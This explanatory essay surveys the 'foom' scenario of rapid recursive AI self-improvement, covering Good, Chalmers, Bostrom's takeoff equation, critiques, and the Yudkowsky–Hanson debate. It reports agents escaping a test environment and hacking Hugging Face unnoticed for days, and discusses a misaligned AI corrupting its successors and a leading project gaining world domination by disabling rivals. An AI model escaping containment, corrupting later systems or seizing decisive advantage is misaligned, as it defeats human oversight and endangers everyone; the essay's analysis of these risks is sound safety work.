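# The foom scenario: rapid AI self-improvement, and why researchers take it seriously while judging present systems low-risk

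## What the foom scenario claims

The foom scenario is a hypothetical future in which an AI system roughly as able as a human researcher builds a better system, that system builds a better one still, and the process continues until AI far exceeds human ability, too quickly for people to react. The word "foom" imitates the sound of something shooting upwards. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, dates its use among AI researchers to 2008.

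Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next one even better, though people may still do part of the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its signatories include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Superintelligence means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Foom is a very fast takeoff driven by the AI improving itself.

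### I. J. Good's argument

The idea is much older than the word "foom". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician Good (1962) suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then working up to that of a human baby. The next steps were to educate the machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development of science at that point, by which he meant one far faster than ever before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, but added that he might be wrong.

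Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form that later writers quote. As numbered steps it runs like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. People will at some point build such a machine.
3. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
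4. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine can do the same in its turn, and so can the next.
6. So machine intelligence climbs and leaves human intelligence far behind.

The argument depends on the claim that design is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that was better than everyone at building machines would speed up progress, because the machines it built would be even better at building machines. Superhuman skill at chess would not have this effect, since people would go on building chess machines at the same rate as before.

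This step follows almost directly from Good's definition, which covers everything intellectual. But the philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, shows that the argument does not require general intelligence. A single capacity, such as programming ability, is enough if gains in it bring proportionate gains in the ability to create systems that have it, and if the other abilities people care about rise along with it. So a system that was excellent at AI research but poor at much else could start the loop.

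Whether the loop then grows or dies away is more doubtful. Growth requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers this the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one to attack. If a 10% gain in intelligence led to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, improvement would never stop, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level. Growth would also stop if intelligence had a ceiling, or if more intelligent systems were not much better designers. In 1962, Good called it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed, but this was a hunch. Bostrom expressed the same uncertainty in an equation in his 2014 argument for a fast takeoff.

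The numbered steps also include no timescale, so the sequence of ever better machines could take hours or centuries. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster machines shorten the design cycle itself. If each doubling of speed takes two years of work as the machines experience it, the doublings take two calendar years, then one, then six months, and the infinite series would finish within four years. Physical limits would stop it at some point. Either explosion could happen without the other. To argue that Good's sequence would be quick, Chalmers adds the premise that the machines run on hardware much faster than brains. Even then, he allows "soon after" to mean within decades, which is much slower than foom requires.

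Good was hopeful. He opened his 1965 abstract by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and in his most famous sentence he called it the last invention people need ever make. Quotations often omit his condition, "provided that the machine is docile enough", though Gizmodo includes it.

### Four claims that go under one name

Arguments about self-improving AI tend to slide between four different claims:

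1. AI helps with AI research.
2. AI does all of the AI research.
3. Progress in AI then accelerates.
4. The acceleration outruns people's ability to respond.

Only the last of these is foom.

Nobody seriously disputes that AI helps with AI development. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists cases going back a decade, including a 2016 project that used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

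Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says "We are not there yet". Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) only for this end point, while Ord applies the term to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Fortune notes that the leading companies do not share a definition. One executive can therefore announce that RSI has begun while another says it is years away, even if they agree on all the facts.

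Automating AI research does not necessarily accelerate progress, because research problems may get harder faster than the automated researchers get better. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews systems that try to improve themselves and finds that most level off quickly. One well-known method, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, stops producing gains after a few rounds. The paper distinguishes weak RSI, where a system gets better at tasks inside a fixed framework, from strong RSI, where it gets better at improving itself, and finds no deployed system that has convincingly achieved the strong kind. These small-scale results are a fair warning against assuming that any self-improvement loop will compound, but they are weaker evidence about a company that feeds each new model into a research operation with fresh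 data, thousands of experiments and outside tests of what works.

Acceleration also doesn't require full automation. In the future Anthropic considers most likely, people still choose research directions and judge results while AI does most of the rest, and the efficiency gains still compound.

Whether people can respond depends on the people as well as on the machines. If AI progress doubled in speed, regulators and safety researchers would be badly stretched but could still respond. If several years of progress arrived in a few months, a legislature could still be scheduling hearings about one model when a model two generations newer was already in use. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) records that many researchers reject the idea of an intelligence explosion outright, and it matters which of the four claims they are rejecting.

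### How a model is made, and where AI already does the work

AI research and development (AI R&D) is a chain of quite different jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists them in order.

Developers first collect immense amounts of text, code, images and sound, largely from the internet. They clean this data, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. AI already helps by generating synthetic data, artificial examples used in place of human ones.

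Pretraining comes next. The model is a neural network, made of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The network processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. AI agents now write much of the code for this work and help keep the training systems running. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same job would take a person two to three days.

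In post-training, developers refine the base model. They may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes people judge which outputs are good. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the model can learn from which of its own attempts succeed, without human grading.

Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification, and they also look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. AI does some of this checking. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the company's code, and Claude grades how well other Claude sessions went, so part of the checking now depends on the same family of systems that is being checked.

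Finally, developers combine the model with other software and deploy it. Tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer to operate turn the model into an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with limited human oversight. Companies can deploy agents internally before anyone outside sees them. An agent inside an AI company can work on the next model, which closes the loop.

People still choose the goals and judge the results. Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctorate on self-improving AI, told Schlak that the real gap is verification, because an AI that cannot tell whether its own result is any good may stall after the first cycle. Anthropic also locates the remaining gap in judgement, though it sees the gap narrowing. METR's measurement of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic covers how much of the work AI now does and how much faster that makes a company.

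### Software, hardware and the amount of compute

Three things can improve when AI gets better at AI research. The first is software, which covers algorithms, code, data and the way a company organises its research. The second is hardware, meaning the quality of the chips. The third is the amount of compute, meaning how many chips a developer has running, which depends on factories, buildings, electricity and money.

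Some loops take much longer than others. A better chip design has to be manufactured and a larger data centre has to be built, which Chan and colleagues estimate takes years. A software improvement can be used in research almost at once. If someone finds a way to run a model with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and all of them can look for further savings. This is why researchers are interested in an explosion from software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

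Software improvement involves more than rewriting code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes two other ways the loop could run, through data and through many agents that divide up the work and specialise. The software loop also has slow parts. Experiments use up compute, and a large training run can take three months or more however quickly the agents wrote the code. Developers can avoid some of that wait by improving an existing model through post-training, but nobody knows how much they can improve a model this way.

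### Why speed is dangerous

A fast rise in AI capability leaves less time to find faults. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in a cybersecurity test had escaped their test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Schlak, nobody noticed for several days. At the present pace of AI progress, a few days make little difference. If a year of progress took one month, a fault that went unnoticed for five days would have lasted through what is now two months of development. It might also have spread, because a faulty system that helps build its successor can pass the fault on. Ord raises the possibility of a single AI with the wrong aims deliberately corrupting every AI that comes after it.

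Rapid self-improvement would also leave less time to adapt. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine. Defence might keep up better in computer security, where finding and patching holes are both largely digital work. Policymakers already face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may mean choosing useless or harmful measures, and waiting for proof leaves people exposed. Faster progress makes waiting more dangerous but does not help policymakers choose better early measures.

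The third danger is larger jumps in capability between releases. When each model is only somewhat stronger than the last, people can learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do and correct course. Ord points out that larger jumps take that chance away. They also widen the gap between a leading developer and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

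Chan and colleagues acknowledge three counterpoints. AI could speed up safety research along with everything else. It may also become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, well before it does so in general. Finally, laboratory experiments and supply chains would slow the effect of even a superhuman AI on the rest of technology.

### Present systems and future ones

Two terms describe how bad the outcome could be. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control. An existential threat is something that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed many millions of people would be catastrophic but not existential if humanity could still recover.

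When assessors say that a present model poses low catastrophic risk, they are judging that model's current abilities and safeguards. A low rating does not mean the model is harmless, as Hugging Face's experience shows. The foom scenario is a conditional claim about later systems. It says that if AI can do AI research, and if each gain in ability leads to enough further gain quickly enough, then AI will improve too fast for people to keep up. Those conditions do not yet hold, so the mildness of today's systems can neither refute nor prove the claim. People who expect foom and people who expect self-improvement to stall both predict fairly mild systems until the point where rapid improvement would begin, so today's mildness is little evidence for either view.

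To assess the foom scenario, it would help to know whether a more capable model produces proportionately more research, how long each round of improvement takes, and which jobs still need people. On the first question, Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not reached the level needed to set off an intelligence explosion, but that the gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

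## Bostrom's 2014 argument for a fast takeoff

Good's argument left open how long the sequence of ever better machines would take. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, devoted the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) to how long a machine about as capable as a person would take to become far more capable than everyone put together. He concluded that this would probably take anything from minutes to a few years, though he did not rule out a transition lasting decades.

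Bostrom treats when a takeoff begins and how fast it proceeds as separate questions. Someone can believe that human-level AI is a century away and also that superintelligence would follow within a week.

### Three speeds of takeoff

Bostrom defines a takeoff as starting when a machine matches the intelligence of an ordinary adult who has the information and technology available in a developed country in 2014. It ends when the machine is vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. The length of this period determines how people can respond.

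A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. People could try a policy and replace it if it failed. They could train experts, build new security systems, and negotiate treaties to prevent an arms race. Most plans made before the takeoff would become obsolete as people developed better ones.

A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. That leaves some time to respond, but not enough to design new institutions, so governments would have to rely on existing ones. A small group of insiders might keep the project secret. If a government found out, it could nationalise the project or shut it down.

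A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and could be over before anyone noticed anything unusual. If it took days, people might still manage a simple action, comparable to opening the briefcase that holds the nuclear codes, but only if they had planned it in advance.

Bostrom admits that a fast takeoff sounds fanciful. The nearest precedents are the Agricultural Revolution, which took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution, which took decades to centuries. He writes that the base rate for a change of a fast takeoff's size and speed is zero. His case therefore has to rest on the mechanism that would produce one.

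Bostrom's categories do not quite match current usage. An intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense could last several months, which would make it only a moderate takeoff on his scale. He never claims that a takeoff lasting hours is more likely than one lasting months. His conclusion covers fast and moderate takeoffs together, so an objection that rules out only a takeoff lasting hours leaves much of it unaffected.

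### Effort divided by difficulty

The argument is built around an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve per unit of effort. Bostrom calls the equation "merely qualitative" because he has no units for any of the three quantities. In *Superintelligence 6*, her notes for an online reading group on the book, Grace (2014) describes it as true by definition. High recalcitrance just means that a lot of effort produces little improvement. The equation therefore predicts nothing without a claim about how effort and recalcitrance change as the machine gets smarter.

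Three simple claims lead to three very different futures. Suppose intelligence starts at 1 and initially rises at 1 unit a year.

If effort and recalcitrance both stay constant, intelligence rises at a constant rate. For example, a team of fixed size, working on a problem that gets neither easier nor harder, adds the same amount of intelligence every month.

Now suppose the machine does all the work of improving itself, so that effort equals its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is a constant, k, the equation becomes dI/dt = I/k. The solution is I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the starting level. Intelligence therefore grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals.

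Finally, suppose that recalcitrance also falls as intelligence rises, halving whenever intelligence doubles. A machine twice as intelligent then puts twice the effort into a problem half as hard, so it improves four times as fast. The equation becomes dI/dt = I², and if intelligence starts at 1, the solution is I = 1/(1 − t). Intelligence therefore grows without limit as t approaches one year.

| Months elapsed | Constant effort and recalcitrance | Effort rises with intelligence | Effort rises and recalcitrance falls |
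|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 11 | 1.92 | 2.50 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 2.72 | no finite value |

Halfway through the year, the three machines are still fairly close in intelligence, and an observer with a crude test might not be able to tell which path a machine was on.

Bostrom then considers a more realistic version of the last case. People put in a constant effort, and the system's capability doubles every 18 months, which was roughly the historical pace of computing. Constant effort produces exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls as capability rises. At some point the system contributes as much to its own improvement as people do. Its next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the three after that take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. Just under 18 months after that point, the system is a thousand times as capable as it was then.

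The formula gives infinity at exactly 18 months, where it no longer applies because physical limits would intervene. The assumption of constant effort is a more serious weakness. Bostrom concedes in an endnote that the money and the number of people going into chip-making had been growing all along. If effort was rising, past progress does not show that recalcitrance was falling. He suggests that software improvements may make up the difference, but he offers no measurement. Researchers tried to measure this only later, and one of their estimates is central to the 2026 calculation of a software-only explosion.

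Recalcitrance can also rise. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the growing effort, and intelligence grows linearly again. If it rises more slowly, for instance with the square root of intelligence, growth still accelerates, though less than exponentially. So a takeoff can speed up even while each improvement is harder to find than the last.

### The crossover

The table's two accelerating columns assume that the machine does all the work on itself from the first day, but a real system would start with a lot of help. Bostrom divides the effort into contributions from the system, the rest of its project, and the wider world, such as better chips and published research. The crossover is the point after which the system contributes more than the project and the world combined. From then on, every gain in its ability produces a nearly proportional gain in the effort behind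 the next one.

Grace illustrates this with Google. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its staff also search for things, perhaps for a couple of minutes a day, or 0.5% of their working time. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their working time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is too small to notice. If Google's products also drove its employees to work, organised their thoughts and arranged their meals, a 10% improvement in everything might make the staff nearly 10% more productive, and Google would then have reached the crossover.

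An AI that writes most of a company's code has not necessarily reached the crossover. Bostrom weights effort by quality and requires the system to lead in all the significant kinds of improvement, which would presumably include choosing experiments and judging their results. He also expects that the crossover may be drawn out, with the system overtaking its developers at one task after another.

Effort would probably also grow before the crossover, because a project that had just produced a human-level machine would attract money, researchers and computers, as would its competitors. Bostrom expects the increase to be largest if the breakthrough is unexpected, because a small field would then suddenly become a very large one.

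### Why a human-level machine might be easy to improve

Rising effort does not help much if recalcitrance rises faster. Bostrom accepts that it often does, because people tend to make the easiest improvements first. In rich countries, better diet and schooling have already delivered most of what they can for human intelligence. Enormous effort to make organisations work better increases humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year. But recalcitrance can also fall. A jigsaw puzzle is easy at the edges and hard in the middle, then gets easy again because so few places remain for the last pieces.

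He thinks something similar could happen to AI at around the human level, for several reasons.

One reason Bostrom gives for a possible fast takeoff is that a single missing insight might be holding back progress. If programmers had solved all the other problems while they searched for it, finding it could take a machine from below human level to far above it in one step. He describes a related case in which an AI has two parts, one with many specialised tricks and the other capable of general reasoning. As long as the general part gives worse answers than the tricks, improving it makes no visible difference. Once it gives better answers, the whole system starts to improve as fast as that part does.

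Another is unused hardware. If the first human-level program ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy enough machines to run thousands of copies. Bostrom calls this a hardware overhang, meaning the computing power needed for a big jump already exists when the software is written. He notes that the overhang would be much smaller if the first such system needed a supercomputer.

Existing text could provide a third boost. Bostrom imagines a machine that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads as fast as the web-scanning software of 2014, one example of which processed 500 million pages. The machine could absorb the Library of Congress in a few weeks and would then know far more than any human, without any improvement to its algorithms.

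Bostrom's last reason concerns how people perceive progress. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that people see a vast distance between the village idiot and Einstein, though the two are almost at the same point on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. An AI that climbed this scale at a steady pace would look stupid for years and then pass through the whole human range in perhaps a month. Since the AI never speeds up, this example is more a reason to expect surprise than to expect low recalcitrance.

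### From a fast takeoff to a decisive advantage

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for a project to achieve complete world domination. Whether a takeoff gives the leading project this advantage depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with how far behind the next project is in time.

To estimate how far the leading project would be ahead of the runner-up, Bostrom looks at six technologies over which the great powers competed, including the atomic bomb, the first satellites and the first human spaceflights. The runner-up was behind by 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. A takeoff lasting days would be shorter than even the smallest of these gaps, so the leader would finish before anyone else started. If takeoff lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

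The moderate case is less obvious. Suppose a takeoff lasts one year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and the leader is six months ahead. Although the two takeoffs overlap, when the leader finishes, its rival is only six months in and still three months short of the crossover. The leader could use those three months to disable the rival and make its position permanent. Bostrom compares this to two cyclists climbing a hill, where the gap widens once the one in front goes over the top.

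Bostrom acknowledges that rivals can erode a leader's advantage by copying ideas, hiring away staff and spying, and that a thief could carry off an AI on a memory stick because it is software. But a machine has no disgruntled employees, and a leader that is far enough ahead may be using methods its followers cannot yet understand.

*Superintelligence* is weaker on how a lead in intelligence becomes control of the physical world. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), an essay on an effective altruism forum, points out that new weapons and technologies require experiments, prototypes, raw materials and factories, and that chemical reactions and construction cannot run at computer speed, however much an AI thinks. One reader replied in the comments that an AI could order custom DNA by post and use it to start self-replicating machinery, which would grow from almost nothing in days.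 That reply relies on a technology nobody has built. Bostrom's argument can still hold without it if the leader stays ahead while the factories are built, but other people would then have much longer to notice and object.

### Grace's objection: the easy gains would already be gone

Grace breaks the chapter's argument into ten steps, some of which she had to supply herself, and judges its case for faster over slower takeoffs "weak". She adds that this does not make the conclusion false.

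She objects that the hardware and reading arguments depend on a human-level AI appearing fully formed, with the easy gains still untouched. A machine that reads at enormous speed would probably have read most of the internet before it reached human level, and if extra computers are cheap and useful, its developers would probably have bought them already. Any remaining gains would work only once.

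Events have largely proved Grace right about reading. Pretraining on internet text now comes first, so the first human-level system will not have a large body of unread text to learn from. A member of Grace's reading group suggested that weaker systems might be unable to read at all, in which case all that text would become available suddenly. The same member noted that the sudden ability to read would then need explaining.

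The hardware argument has held up better, in a changed form. Developers did not leave their chips idle, but training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the same chips can run a great many copies. If the model is a capable researcher, the company gains a large research staff all at once, although those copies must share the chips with customers and with their own experiments.

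*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes a similar objection to the other reasons, calling them circular. It argues that the two-part AI takes off quickly only if its general part is already improving quickly, and that the short distance from village idiot to Einstein could still take a long time to cover. One reader answered, reasonably, that distance and time should at least be related. The essay also finds it implausible that something as complicated as intelligence would be missing only a single insight. Another reader supported this by quoting the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who knew of no really good historical examples and said that a weaker version of the key idea has nearly always come first. His best counterexample to gradual progress in general is the nuclear bomb, where the jump came from the physics, since nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.

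The argument then depends mostly on rising effort, and here Grace's main doubt is about the crossover. Interest in promising technologies often grows without any one project coming to supply most of its own inputs. The chapter gives no estimate of how much effort would grow or how far off the crossover is. Grace also questions whether more effort brings much more progress. As a first test she chose renewable energy, where government funding rose sharply around 1980 after an oil crisis. She found surprisingly little sign of the increase in the measures of progress, some of which were almost perfectly straight lines.

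A brief look at one technology is weak evidence, as she more or less says. AI also differs from solar panels in the most important respect, because an AI that is good at AI research can help design better AI. This was central to Good's argument, and it is the best answer to her complaint that the chapter gives no reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. In 2014 she found it hard to imagine any project producing most of its own inputs. That is easier to imagine now that AI agents write much of the code at AI companies, but her request for numbers was fair, and the chapter contains none.

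### Benthall's objection: prediction has limits

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tries to show that recalcitrance must eventually be high. He begins with a version of the equation in which effort and recalcitrance both increase linearly with intelligence. Growth then settles to a constant rate, and no explosion occurs. He mistakenly writes that Bostrom does not mention the possibility of rising recalcitrance. Bostrom's book discusses it several times and argues that effort might grow faster.

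His more original point is about prediction, which he takes to be part of any kind of intelligence. He models a predicting machine with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis H before the data D came in. P(D|H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true, and P(H|D) is the probability of the hypothesis given the data. In this model, a machine can predict better in only four ways. It can calculate the formula more accurately, until the calculation is exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with a better prior, but Benthall argues that it has no intelligent way to choose one, because the prior is by definition whatever it did not learn from data. Or it can get better data, which requires interacting with the outside world. A machine that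 only rewrites its own code will therefore run out of improvements.

This argument is convincing about the final stage of the process, and Bostrom also expects growth to slow near physical limits. But a ceiling affects a takeoff only if it is close. People are very far from being perfect Bayesian reasoners, so a machine could be far above them and still far below the limit. The claim about priors also fits the theoretical model better than it fits actual AI research. A neural network's design works much like a prior, because it determines which patterns the network learns easily. Researchers try different designs and keep the ones that predict new data best, and an AI could do the same.

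The remaining objection is that self-improvement depends on data and hardware. A system inside an AI company can obtain both, since it can run experiments, generate problems whose answers a computer can check, and ask for more chips. All of this takes resources and time, and Ord's 2026 analysis examines how long each round takes. Benthall says his argument is not decisive and recommends that people who worry about AI turn to policy on who can collect and store data.

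Yoshua Bengio raised a related doubt in 2015, suggesting that AI might one day hit "a kind of wall" because the complexity of problems grows exponentially (quoted in Brundage, 2015, *Taking superintelligence seriously*). Human intelligence might face the same wall, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their larger brains. Bengio called this no more than an informed guess, and in 2026 he signed Chan and colleagues' paper.

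### The missing unit of intelligence

Several critics object that nobody can check an equation about intelligence without a way to measure intelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) says the book's biggest problem is that it neglects the question of what intelligence is. Benthall also notes that effort and recalcitrance have no units. A participant in Grace's reading group asked whether a computer that calculates twice as many square roots in the same time is twice as smart, or smarter by some fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead.

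The claim that intelligence would grow exponentially has no definite meaning until somebody picks a scale for measuring it. If a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and Bostrom does not settle in the book whether "intelligence" should mean the quantity or the logarithm.

This criticism weakens the claim about takeoff speed less than it weakens the equation. The claim concerns the time between a machine matching one person and a machine far surpassing everyone, and the number of months is the same on any scale of intelligence. Bostrom also specifies in an endnote that the most important ability is skill at improving AI, which is narrower than general intelligence and much easier to measure. Researchers can time how long people and machines take to do the same research task, or measure how much a given amount of research improves a model. The critics have shown that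 Bostrom cannot derive a forecast from the chapter's equation, but he does not say that he can.

### What Bostrom said about timing, then and later

In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that his argument does not depend on AI being "on the threshold of a big breakthrough". He thought a breakthrough somewhat likely this century but did not claim to know. He warned that many of the book's points were probably wrong, but he rejected the view that people could safely ignore superintelligence for the time being.

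Bostrom's argument is the original form of a position that many researchers hold today, that the danger is serious but present systems do not pose it. He argued that making a superintelligence safe might take decades, so people should start well before anyone knew how to build one. People misread the argument from the start. Brundage complained of newspaper articles that claimed to debunk the book by listing things the AI of the day could not do, though Bostrom had never said it could do them.

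Bostrom has since changed his mind about how near the breakthrough is. In an interview reported in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, September 2025), he said "It's all happening now". He was impressed by the speed of recent progress and thought the world was on track towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as intelligent as people.

Bostrom's advice has also changed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ordinary human mortality, which superintelligent medicine might cure. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reply to the slogan that if anyone builds such a machine, everyone dies: one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Counting only the interests of people who already exist, Bostrom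 finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Developers would have to recognise when to pause and still be able to do so, which they might manage in a takeoff lasting months but probably not in one lasting hours.

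## The Yudkowsky–Hanson debate on whether one project could pull ahead

Six years before Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about takeoff on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts. Both men expected machine intelligence to change the world faster than industrialization had, but they disagreed about whether anyone would get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could go from obscurity to what Bostrom later called a decisive strategic advantage, while Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together.

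The word "foom" spread from this exchange. Hanson used it in the title of a November 2008 post, "AI Go Foom", in which he tried to summarise Yudkowsky's argument. Yudkowsky described the origin of life as "Life Go FOOM" in a comment from about the same time. Readers of Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) later asked what the letters stood for, and one had found a dictionary that defined the word as the sound of a muffled explosion.

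### Where the two men agreed

Hanson began by saying that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost without precedent, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that one hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. He thought that working software copies of human brains, called emulations, would probably come first.

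Hanson also expected rapid change. He divides history into long periods of steady growth separated by rare jumps, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the pattern held, the next transition would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to every month. In a later post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he is a little more cautious, expecting the transition to last roughly a decade and the economy then to double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. Institutions would struggle to keep up in either case.

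*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's original definition of foom, an even faster rise that takes weeks or hours and ends with an AI far smarter than anything else around. Ten days after writing it, he added that a foom lasting two years would support the same argument.

### Yudkowsky: an optimizer that improves itself

Yudkowsky calls anything that reliably hits small targets in a huge space of possibilities an optimization process. If you shuffle the parts of a car at random, you almost never get a car, so whatever produces cars must have optimizing power. Natural selection has it, and so do people. His argument then runs like this:

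1. Until now, the optimizer itself has hardly changed. Evolution produced cats, but cats did not improve evolution. People produced science, but science has not redesigned the human brain.
2. Occasionally a product did improve the optimizer a little, as sexual reproduction did for evolution and writing did for human thought. Everything afterwards went faster.
3. An AI that can redesign itself completely has no unchanging part, so every gain in its ability goes back into producing the next gain.
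4. A loop like that will probably either run down or run away.
5. The improvements stay mostly inside the AI that makes them, so one system runs away and leaves the others behind.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky explains the feedback with bonds. An investor who holds a fixed number of bonds accumulates interest linearly, y = mt. An investor who uses the interest to buy more bonds follows dy/dt = my, which gives exponential growth, as in Bostrom's case of constant recalcitrance. Human technology already grows roughly exponentially, although the brains behind it stay the same. He argues that growth should be faster than exponential if the technology also improved the researchers. His simplest model, dy/dt = e^y, has the solution y = −ln(C − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches the constant C. He does not believe that growth would really become infinite, and he doubts that any equation can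 predict the path of a real takeoff.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. The reaction depended on k, the average number of further fissions caused by the neutrons from one fission. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi calculated that k would pass 1 between layers 56 and 57, and it did. At a k of 1.0006, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes, long enough for fourteen doublings, or an increase by a factor of about 16,000. At a k of 0.9994 the reaction would have died away, so anyone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong.

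Yudkowsky admits that the comparison is inexact, since one fission is much like the next, while every software improvement has to be a new invention. Readers of *Hard Takeoff* also objected that m in the bond equation can have any value, so the equation fits a slow takeoff as well as a fast one. One reader asked how somebody who refuses to predict numbers could rule out a gradual takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that the range of speeds people would experience as gradual is tiny compared with the range of possible speeds, so an AI would almost certainly be much slower or much faster. His reply would hold if the AI's speed were drawn at random, but the same reader pointed out that people do all the early work on the AI and build its parts, which ties its early progress to human timescales.

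Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue that the self-improvement loop would not stall. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and the two species separated only a few million years ago. Natural selection does not seem to have needed a thousand times as much pressure to get from one to the other. He concludes that improving a mind had not become drastically harder by the time it reached the human level, and that since evolved designs are poor, there should be plenty left to improve. *Surprised by Brains* presents the same history as a dialogue, in which a sceptic grants that brains might work 50% faster than natural selection but is appalled when a believer suggests a factor of a thousand.

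Hanson thought a factor of four in brain size was far too little evidence about diminishing returns. He also did not see why visible flaws should be easy to correct, and wrote that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

### Why the gains might stay in one place

None of this would give one project the lead if others could copy its improvements, but Yudkowsky thought they mostly could not. In 2008 every ambitious AI project had its own design, and nobody could buy a package of knowledge and plug it into a new program. Two AIs that had each learned the concept of an apple would, in effect, store it in different languages. It would be much easier for an AI to rewrite its own code than to sell the change to an AI with a different design.

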